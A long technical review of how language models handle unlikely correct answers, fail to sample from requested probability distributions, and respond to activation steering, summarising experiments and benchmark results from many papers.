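The difference between common and rare tasks shrank more. On the original tasks, o1 did about equally well on both versions of each pair, but its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded messages with less likely solutions better when the letters were shifted by 13 than by 12. On acronyms, it scored 100% and 99.9% on the two versions, but used far more tokens when it had to take the second letter of each word instead of the first.

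They suggest two ways the effect could survive this kind of training. o1 still generates its reasoning one token at a time, so it can get an unlikely string wrong there, just as it can in an answer. If o1 also compares several lines of reasoning, it might favour one because its conclusion looks like a more plausible sentence. They can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI hasn't published how o1 works.

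### Copying errors and changing famous phrases

If more capable models extract stronger evidence, accuracy on unlikely answers should rise with model size, but for a while the opposite seemed to happen. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, and several of those eleven have an unlikely correct answer.

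In Resisting Correction, the model has to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Memo Trap asks the model to give a famous phrase a different ending, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new value, such as 462 for π, and then asks for the first digit of that value. For each task, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and familiar answers, so the results don't depend on a sampling setting. People agreed with the correct answers on every example checked.

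Most model families got steadily worse at Memo Trap as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. This trend reversed at the largest sizes in several families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute these results to a conflict between what the model learned in training and the information in the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on what they learned. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior and the evidence both grow, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. The table uses invented numbers to show how accuracy could first fall and then recover.

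| Model | Prior odds for "fonder" | Evidence for "heavy" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | "heavy" by 1.5 to 1 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | "fonder" by 10 to 1 |
| Large | 2,000 to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | "heavy" by 10 to 1 |

The small model has barely memorized the proverb, so the instruction needs only a weak effect to change the output. The medium model has memorized the proverb well, but the instruction's effect is still too weak to override it. By then, memorization can't raise the probability of the proverb's usual wording much further, but the instruction's effect can keep growing in larger models.

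*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. It kept falling on four tasks, including Redefine, and improved throughout on one. The recovery was often small, and on Resisting Correction the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest.

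Changing the prompt also helped. With a single worked example, performance on the four declining tasks levelled off or recovered at the largest size. When the example included its reasoning, all but the smallest PaLM models improved on Memo Trap. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so both can only have strengthened the evidence in the prompt.

The same tasks were much less of a problem for reasoning models of 2025. Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave nine of them to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and varied how long the models reasoned (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). All three models copied mistakes more accurately when they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. On most other tasks, accuracy stayed level or rose.

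These results don't measure how much of the original effect remains in the newer models, because Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, not the probability of the correct answer. Another of their experiments suggests that familiar text can still mislead a reasoning model. They worded a trivial counting question like a famous paradox and added distracting sentences. The model o3 did better with more distractions, possibly because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

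### Wrong answers on request

One direct way to make an instruction conflict with the likely text is to request a wrong or unexpected answer. Pattern Match Suppression, one of the contest's tasks, comes close to this. Its prompt is an instruction to write six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", followed by the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The expected ending is B, so the correct answer is another A.

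All the models did badly. Among the larger ones, only GPT-4, a fine-tuned version of it and the GPT-3 models with post-training got any examples right. The largest PaLM scored far below chance without a worked example. When the prompt included an example with its reasoning, PaLM's accuracy rose with model size. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 did better on this task when it reasoned for longer. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, since a new symbol would also be unexpected, but they compared only the probabilities of A and B, and people had no trouble choosing the intended answer.

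Results are harder to interpret when a question has many possible wrong answers, because a low temperature favours one likely token over many less likely ones, as in the guessing game. Suppose researchers ask a model for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" It gives "Paris" a probability of 20% and divides the other 80% equally among 100 other cities. At temperature 1 it gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, but at 0.5 it does so only 14% of the time. A researcher who saw only the answers at 0.5 might conclude that the model can't avoid giving the right answer, even though it assigned most of its probability to wrong ones. Memo Trap avoids this problem by specifying the required ending.

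No model can reliably write the least likely next word after the prompt that asks for it, because any word it reliably writes there has a high probability. A request for the least likely next word therefore makes sense only if it refers to some other context, such as the same sentence without the instruction. An accurate predictor could then comply, just as it could write random letters after a prompt that calls for them.

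### Log loss or the training text

McCoy and colleagues attribute their results to the problem that developers train a model to solve, which depends on the training task, the training text and the design of the network. Their comparisons mostly concern the text. When one model decodes rot-13 but not a shift of 12, the training task and the network are the same for both ciphers, and the main difference is how often each cipher appears in the training text. This is good evidence that frequency matters.

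This evidence can't show that log loss is responsible, because all five models were trained with it. The researchers acknowledge this. They expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to how likely a string is, and any system that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks.

Inverse scaling is weaker evidence against log loss than it first appears. Models that predicted text better did worse on the tasks, but accuracy recovered on six tasks with the largest PaLM, which was also trained to predict text. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean more trouble with unlikely answers. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in several ways at once, including the amount of computation and often the amount of text used to train them.

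Post-training also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the next-token loss. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and in GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers. Raters who like correct spelling could have taught a model to fix mistakes that it should have copied. Post-training improved o1's accuracy, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. Reinforcement learning rewarded o1 for correct answers and also taught it to write long reasoning, and either could have caused the improvement.

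Small models would allow cleaner tests. To measure the effect of the text, a researcher could train two identical networks with log loss, one on an ordinary corpus and one on a copy with shifts of 12 and 13 swapped. If frequency explains why accuracy peaks at 13, the second network's accuracy should peak at 12. To measure the effect of the loss, the researcher could train both networks on the same corpus, one with log loss and one with a different loss function. If both decoded "chanted" as "changed" equally often, log loss wouldn't be the cause of the error.

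## Requests for random output

Some prompts ask for a distribution of answers. If a user tells a model to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" otherwise, no single reply is right or wrong. Each request starts without a record of the last, so the model can't keep count. If it has to reply with one word at temperature 1, it can comply only by giving "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" a probability of 0.3. The replies over many requests therefore show directly how much control a prompt has over the next-token distribution.

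A model with a low log loss may still fail to give random output when asked, because the best forecast copies the habits of whoever wrote the text, as with the random letters earlier. People who try to name a random number pick 7 too often, as West and Potts (2025) point out in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*.

Temperature can also distort the result. A model that assigned "heads" a probability of exactly 0.7 would output it about 80% of the time at a temperature of 0.6. Most of the experiments below used a temperature of 1.

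### Scoring the replies

The usual measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and the model answers "heads" 95% of the time and "tails" 5%, both differences are 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. A model that always answers "heads" scores 0.30. Always giving the same answer produces a larger distance when the target is more spread out. For a fair ten-sided die, the distance is 0.9.

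Even a perfect sampler misses the target distribution slightly in a finite number of draws. With 200 flips of a 70/30 coin, its average distance from the target is about 0.026. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) subtracts this expected distance from the measured distance and calls the remainder excess distance.

Other researchers use a statistical test that the model passes or fails. The test estimates how often a perfect sampler would deviate from the requested distribution by at least as much as the model did, and the model fails if that frequency is below a chosen threshold. The difficulty of passing depends on the threshold and the number of draws, so pass rates from different papers aren't comparable.

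### One draw per request

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on fifteen distributions, ranging from a coin that gives "1" 70% of the time to curves with extreme values. For each distribution, they sent 1,000 separate requests for one number. Of the 165 combinations of model and distribution, only one passed, a model simulating the coin. Seven of the eleven models were between 0.29 and 0.32 from the coin's target, about the same as if they had answered "1" every time.

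Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It chose A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it chose B every time. In another test, they asked for 1 and 5 with a probability of one half each and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o never chose 2, 3 or 4, but it never chose 5 either. The instructions affected which answer it gave, but it didn't give the answers in the proportions requested.

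GPT-4o favoured certain numbers when the request didn't state a target. It answered 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 7 in 97% of requests for one from 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time.

A higher temperature can't fix errors this large. For some targets, the score of GPT-4o's top answer was more than 14 units above the next. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the user would have to set the temperature to about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

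The order of the options can matter too. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", and it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right". The favourites came after the first two items in both lists, so position explains the pattern better than the words themselves.

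Gu and colleagues also tested a case in which predictability helps an attacker. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request, chosen at random with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits will attack the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds 75% of the time against a guard that chooses evenly, and no guard can do better. Over 1,024 requests, the models' choices were so uneven that the attack would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

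*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 448 tasks. Some tasks name a distribution to sample from. In others, the model reads a description of a situation or a short program and gives one possible result. One task lists the chance that each of six components fails an inspection, and the model answers with a possible number of failures. The model answers each task in 100 separate requests, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets in the share of answers at or below any given value.

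The pass mark is lenient. By the standard formula for the test, a model fails only if the largest gap exceeds about 0.22. A model that split 90/10 on a 70/30 coin would pass, as would one that always answered "heads" for an 80/20 coin. Even so, the best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed only 32.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%. When the researchers tested only two answers per task, Claude passed 97.8%, because two plausible answers rarely fail the test.

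Temperature made a large difference for some models on this benchmark. Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code tasks was about 5% at a temperature of 0.1, 34% at 1 and 40% at 1.2. This is consistent with the result for GPT-4o, because a slightly higher temperature can help when the gap between scores is small.

### Many draws in one reply

Models score better when one reply contains many draws. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 numbers in one reply. Eight of the eleven models passed the test for at least one distribution. The median pass rate was 7%, and the highest was 40%. GPT-4o passed for all three of the simplest distributions.

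The difference arises because the model can see its earlier draws when it makes each new one. Suppose a model has written "heads" nine times in a row under a 70/30 instruction. It can now raise the probability of "tails" above 30% to bring the running total closer to 70/30. It could even repeat the same block of seven heads and three tails. The overall frequencies would be exactly right, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every flip.

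When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 digits in one reply, the sequence could repeat itself every ten digits. Across many such replies, the first digits didn't follow the target distribution. The first digit of a reply has no digits before it, so it is equivalent to a separate request for one digit.

West and Potts found a subtler pattern in sequences of ten whole numbers from 0 to 10. In truly random sequences, the most common number of repeats is three, and only about one sequence in 650 (11!/11¹⁰) has none. Yet for every post-trained model they tested, the most common number of repeats was zero. Avoiding repeats evens out how often each number appears, so these models scored much better on sequences than on single numbers, although their sequences were less random than they looked.

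For the same reason, a model that scores higher when asked for a list of values hasn't been shown to sample. When Abaskohi and colleagues asked for ten values at a time on the text and code tasks, Nemotron's pass rate rose from 35% to 52% and OLMo-3-7B's from 6% to 24%, while the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did slightly worse. Their test assumes independent draws, but if a model spaces out the values in its list, they will match the target more closely than independent draws do.

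Zhao and colleagues found that the lists from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 moved further from the target once they exceeded about 1,000 values.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight prompts asked GPT-4o for one draw per request, with additions such as a warning about bias or an instruction to reason step by step. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all eight. The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in one reply, one as a list of examples and the other as a table of probabilities, and the average distance was 0.03 for both.

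The comparison on these targets is less surprising than it looks, because the prompt already states the probabilities and a model can describe the distribution by copying them. Their second experiment is better evidence, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. They took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, race and income. The distance between the combined answers and the real results was 0.46. When they asked the model directly how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22.

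The people GPT-4o imagined hardly varied between requests. In a smaller set of person-question pairs, each repeated fifty times, 57% produced the same answer every time. GPT-4o is therefore a poor substitute for a survey sample, even where it has fairly accurate information about the survey.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 100 flips of a biased coin and asked Llama-3.1-70B whether the flips matched a stated bias. It was usually right. They then had Llama generate its own sets of flips for each bias and put those to the same test. Many sets did not match the requested bias.

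A meteorologist can forecast a 70% chance of rain without being able to make it rain on 70% of days. A language model is different, because its output at temperature 1 is a draw from its own probabilities. But the probabilities it writes in a table and those it assigns to "heads" as the next token come from different computations after different prompts, and nothing in the network's design makes them agree. If a corpus contains many tables of probabilities and few records of people following instructions to randomise, next-token training gives the model much more practice at writing tables than at randomising.

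### Which stage of training is responsible

West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

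The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their next-token probabilities and chose the best reply. A perfectly random player would break even on average. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. The base models also did best in a hiding game and wrote the most original poems in a small contest judged by people.

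Jang and colleagues measured the error at each stage of training in OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from every stage. The model's average distance from five targets was as follows:

| Stage | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

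More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from a Qwen2.5 base model and received trillions of further tokens, mostly without instructions. Its average distance was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Jang and colleagues also subtracted the base model's parameters from the instruction-tuned model's and added part of the difference back to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. The distance grew with the share they added.

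Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pre-training does, so the loss function can't explain the first increase in the table. The training text is the more likely cause. Most example conversations show one good answer to a question, and a model that learns from them may treat a request for a random draw the same way. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, but a researcher could do so by adding properly randomised replies to the example conversations.

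The UnpredictaBench scores agree with the other results. Abaskohi and colleagues describe instruction tuning as a slight benefit, but all three models they compared scored lower after it. On the text and code tasks, the base versions passed 16.6%, 11.3% and 17.8%, and the instruction-tuned versions passed 13.3%, 2.8% and 16.6%.

A base model can do better on these tests without following the instruction. Jang and colleagues used five targets for these comparisons: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 coin and two uneven distributions over five numbers. A program that ignored the stated probabilities and chose evenly among the allowed answers would have an average distance of 0.18, compared with 0.54 for one that always gave the most likely answer.

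| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The base models did no better than the program that ignores the instruction. On the two uneven distributions over five numbers, that program would score 0.30 and 0.40, and the base models scored between 0.30 and 0.37. The instruction-tuned Qwen scored exactly the same as a program that always gives the most likely answer.

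In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues found more direct evidence that base models neglect such instructions. They gave several models a sentence stating how often a coin lands on heads, followed by the start of a sentence reporting a flip, and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. The base models gave "heads" a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models used the figure somewhat more, especially when it was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family of base models, going from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made little difference.

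Post-training makes a model give one answer nearly every time. A separate fault, the weak response to proportions stated in the prompt, is already present in base models, and post-training may slightly reduce it. Base models look random because their answers are spread evenly, which is partly due to how little information the prompt gives.

The fact that GPT-4o always chooses A isn't good evidence that next-token training made it aim to predict its own text. A model with that aim would also always choose A, but base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, spread their answers much more widely.

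### Randomness from outside the model

Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to choose among seven colours with equal probability. Given 0.639, the model multiplied it by 7, dropped the fraction to get 4, and took the colour at position 4, counting from zero, which was purple. Each prompt has one correct answer, so the model only has to make that answer likely. The Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for choosing evenly among ten digits. Drawing from a bell curve, which needs harder arithmetic, required at least 8 billion parameters.

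The researchers also gave models the code of a random number generator and a different starting number, or seed, for each request. Qwen3-8B worked through the code without running it and produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time. When models had to invent the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, which made the output biased again. Letting a model run code didn't always help. The programs usually set no seed, and the test environment apparently started from the same state each time, so separate requests gave the same results. Telling the model to seed the generator from the clock solved this, provided it followed the instruction.

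Xiao and colleagues adapted an older statistical method called rejection sampling. The model accepts or rejects candidate flips from a fair coin, and each rejected flip is replaced with a new one. To produce 70% ones, the model should accept every 1 and accept each 0 with probability 3/7, or about 0.43. Out of 100 candidates, this leaves about 50 ones and 21 zeros, a ratio of about 70 to 30.

The model still has to make one random decision, but errors in that decision have less effect on the result. If it accepts zeros with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.43, an error of 0.17, then 62.5% of the accepted flips are ones instead of 70%, an error of 0.075. Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with 100 requests for each. Compared with direct requests, this method reduced the average error from about 0.20 to 0.06 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.21 to 0.11 for GPT-4.1-nano. Llama's error on direct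 requests also halved when the prompt stated the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning had no consistent effect.

Random changes to the prompt are another outside source of randomness. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the wording of the question between requests. Each imagined person then gave more varied answers, and the distance from the real survey fell by 21%.

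### Asking for the distribution

In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks the model to describe a distribution by listing several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five jokes with probabilities from 0.35 down to 0.08. The program can pick a less likely joke, whereas separate requests might produce the same joke every time. The version of the prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) also tells the model to sample its answers randomly from the full distribution.

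How well this works depends on how accurate the model's written probabilities are. In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's tables were only 0.03 from the target, so a program sampling from them would produce nearly the right distribution. Arabi and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it listed had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. Verbalized sampling reduced the model's excess distance only from 0.589 to 0.518.

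The written probabilities may add little for open-ended questions with many possible answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from putting the answers in one reply, where the model can avoid those it has already written.

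### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also give samples from the distribution instead of stating it. Gupta and colleagues gave models a record of earlier flips, such as "heads, then tails, then tails", and measured the probabilities they assigned to the next one. Three flips reduced the error considerably, and more reduced it further. This worked for base models that had not followed a stated percentage, and it matches their training, since continuing a record is ordinary next-token prediction.

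The researchers found that the models adjusted roughly as Bayes' rule requires, starting from a bias towards heads. For example, suppose a model's initial bias is equivalent to a record of seven heads and three tails. After a further 20 heads and 80 tails, it should give "heads" a probability of 27/110, or about 0.245, which is close to the 0.2 frequency of heads in the new flips.

Even after 100 flips, the models didn't fully reach the target. One reason may be that they give more weight to recent flips. Gupta and colleagues fitted a model in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a factor slightly below one. If that factor were 0.9, the last ten or so flips would dominate, and the estimate for a 70/30 coin would typically be off by about 0.1, no matter how many flips there were.

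Examples helped much less in a chat setting. When Jang and colleagues added sample draws to the prompt, GPT-4o's average distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. The two experiments used different models, and GPT-4o had to answer a request, while the models in the coin experiment continued a list. GPT-4o's preference for one answer may have been too strong for a few examples to overcome.

### Training a model to sample

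Arabi and colleagues tried to correct the model's probabilities directly. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave "heads" a probability of 67.8% for a coin that was supposed to land on heads 0.5% of the time. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which usually scores each answer separately. Scoring answers separately doesn't work for a coin, because "heads" and "tails" are both valid answers and only their frequencies can be wrong.

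Giving a whole group of answers a single score doesn't work either. The training method compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the model learns nothing if all the scores are the same. Arabi and colleagues therefore scored each answer by whether it was too rare or too common among the others. The score is twice the difference between the answer's target probability and its share of the other answers in the group.

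Suppose the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and the model gives ten heads and one tails in a group of eleven answers. For each "heads", nine of the other ten answers are also heads, so it scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.9), or −0.4. The "tails" matches none of the others, so it scores 2 × (0.3 − 0), or 0.6. Training then raises the probability of "tails". If all eleven answers were heads, they would all score −0.6, so the model would learn nothing from the group. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the rarer answer, so it could have trouble with a model as one-sided as GPT-4o.

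After training, the probability of "heads" for the 0.5% coin was 4.1%, which was much better but still about eight times the target. The harder test used 100 targets from five types of distribution that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows the median excess distance and the scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| Method | Excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
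|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training with log loss | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The third row is a generous comparison because the researchers knew the target when they chose each temperature. All the methods left large errors on these unfamiliar distributions. Reinforcement learning did better on tasks closer to its training. In a separate run on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, it removed 80–92% of the excess distance on new prompts, while the model's MMLU score fell by 2 points.

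The log-loss method scored the model against the full stated distribution instead of a single recorded token. It beat reinforcement learning on the training targets and on familiar types of distribution with new parameters, where its excess distance was 0.094, compared with 0.161 for reinforcement learning. Log loss can therefore teach a model to follow stated proportions if the training material contains them, although it also damaged other abilities in this small model.

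## Changing a model's activations while it writes

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations at each token. Anyone with access to the network can use it to change the model's output without retraining the model or changing the prompt or sampling settings. Ordinary training never scores a network altered this way, so steering shows what the learned parameters do under conditions they weren't trained for.

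### Finding a direction and adding it

At each position in the text, a transformer carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own result to it. Write *h* for this vector at some chosen layer, *v* for the steering vector and *a* for the strength. Steering replaces *h* with

*h* + *a* *v*

before the next layer reads it. A larger *a* pushes the text further towards whatever *v* represents, and a negative *a* pushes it away. The parameters don't change, and the push usually continues for as long as the model writes.

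Researchers usually find *v* by comparing two sets of texts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used 500 texts that expressed a concept such as joy and 500 that didn't. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. Features the two sets share, such as grammatical English, should largely cancel, leaving a direction associated with joy.

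Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them become active on text about a recognisable subject, such as cooking. A researcher can pick a feature and add its direction to the activations.

### Why strong steering produces repetition

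Taimeskhanov and colleagues first analysed a simplified network that has learned its training text perfectly and adds *v* just before it computes the token scores. For each token, let *M* be its average log-probability after the texts that express the concept, minus its average after the contrasting texts. Steering multiplies the token's probability by *e* to the power of *aM*, and softmax then rescales the results to sum to one.

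Suppose only three tokens can follow "She looked up and saw the", and *v* steers the model towards writing about the sea. Let *M* be 0 for "clock", 2 for "boat" and 3 for "wave".

| Strength | clock | boat | wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 86% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 46% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 26% | 74% |
| 8 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

"Boat" becomes more likely at first, then less likely because "wave" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens in the simplified network rise and fall in this way, while those with the highest *M* keep rising. The prompt matters less as the strength increases. If it had ended "The fisherman climbed into the" and "boat" had started at 70%, "wave" would still reach 97% at a strength of 10.

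A real network normalises the final hidden vector before computing scores, which preserves its direction but removes most of the information in its length. If two prompts produce hidden vectors that point in opposite directions, (3, 4) and (−3, −4), adding *av* to each with *a* = 50 and *v* = (1, 0) gives (53, 4) and (47, −4), which point within ten degrees of each other. As *a* grows, both vectors approach the direction of *v*, and the next-token distribution comes to depend on *v* alone. The program then draws every token from the same distribution, regardless of the prompt and the text written so far. If "wave" had 80% of the probability, about four in five sampled tokens would be "wave", and greedy decoding would produce only "wave".

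At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for medicine included "cardiovascular" and "neurological". The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters.

Steering at a middle layer is more complicated, because later layers process the altered vector along with the context and can strengthen, weaken or change its effect. When *a* is very large, the outcome is the same as before because, as in Jiang and Haghtalab's proof, normalisation limits how much each later layer can add, while *a* *v* grows without limit. But at the moderate strengths people use, the later layers' contribution matters, and *v* alone doesn't determine the output. The tokens that came to dominate generally matched the simplified theory's prediction when the researchers steered the final layer, but not when they steered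 intermediate ones.

Text can start repeating well before this extreme. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that the altered activations differ in length or direction from those that ordinary text produces, and that the difference can grow from token to token. Steering also suppresses the model's usual continuations, so it may fall back on repetitive ones. Once a phrase has appeared several times, those repeats make another more likely, as they do in unsteered models. The paper's remedies include restoring the activation vector's original length, capping its component along *v* and penalising repeated tokens.

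### The cost in quality

Even weak steering must raise the log loss of a perfectly trained model, because it moves the model's probabilities away from the source's. In the sea example, a strength of 2 raises the average loss on the source's next word from 0.15 bits to 1.30. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that near zero the increase is proportional to the square of the strength, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to a quarter. They measured the loss of real models on a million tokens of web text and found the expected U-shaped curve around zero, with a plateau at high strengths where the context no longer mattered.

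Moderate steering can still be useful, even though stronger steering makes text less fluent. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For five of them, the questions fitted the target better as the steering got stronger, while fluency stayed high over part of the range. Fluency fell at larger strengths. For most of the types, steering matched the target better than a written instruction did.

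The results are less encouraging over a wider range of behaviours. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering worked at least as well as prompting for personality traits and misaligned dispositions, but it handled exact formats badly. It also did much worse when the model had to imitate a public figure, because a single direction can make every sentence more cheerful but carries little information about what a particular politician has said.

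Standard tests can miss this damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of coherence with perplexity (a measure of average log loss) and an instruction-following benchmark. Neither test reliably tracked the decline in coherence. Coherence also fell sooner and faster when the researchers pushed models towards an extreme persona than when they pushed them towards neutral answers.

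### How reliable the vectors are

An average improvement can hide many prompts on which a steering vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts in 40 sets of questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the gap between the two answers' scores changed. For each question, they fitted a line to these measurements, and its slope should be positive if the vector works.

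For several traits, the slope was negative on almost half the questions, partly because of the questions' format. A vector might work much better when the intended answer was labeled "B" rather than "A", or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they built the vectors, and it differed from one trait to another. Format explained much of the variation for some traits but left most of it unexplained for others.

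The same traits tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions, although usually with less effect. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. Tan and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because people most want to steer a model when it doesn't already behave as they wish.

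### Choosing sentences instead of adding vectors

One way to avoid distorting activations is to read them without changing them. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason before answering for six behaviours, such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. After each sentence of a response, they had the model finish the response ten times and recorded how often the behaviour followed. Small changes in wording could affect how often it did. In one example, the model was 70% likely to comply with a request after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% likely after one that began "Alright, so I need to".

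They then trained probes to estimate these probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly judged whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur in 64–91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, did much worse on earlier sentences. Ordinary steering vectors come from text that already shows a behaviour, so a refusal vector, for example, may represent a refusal already in the text better than the tendency to refuse later.

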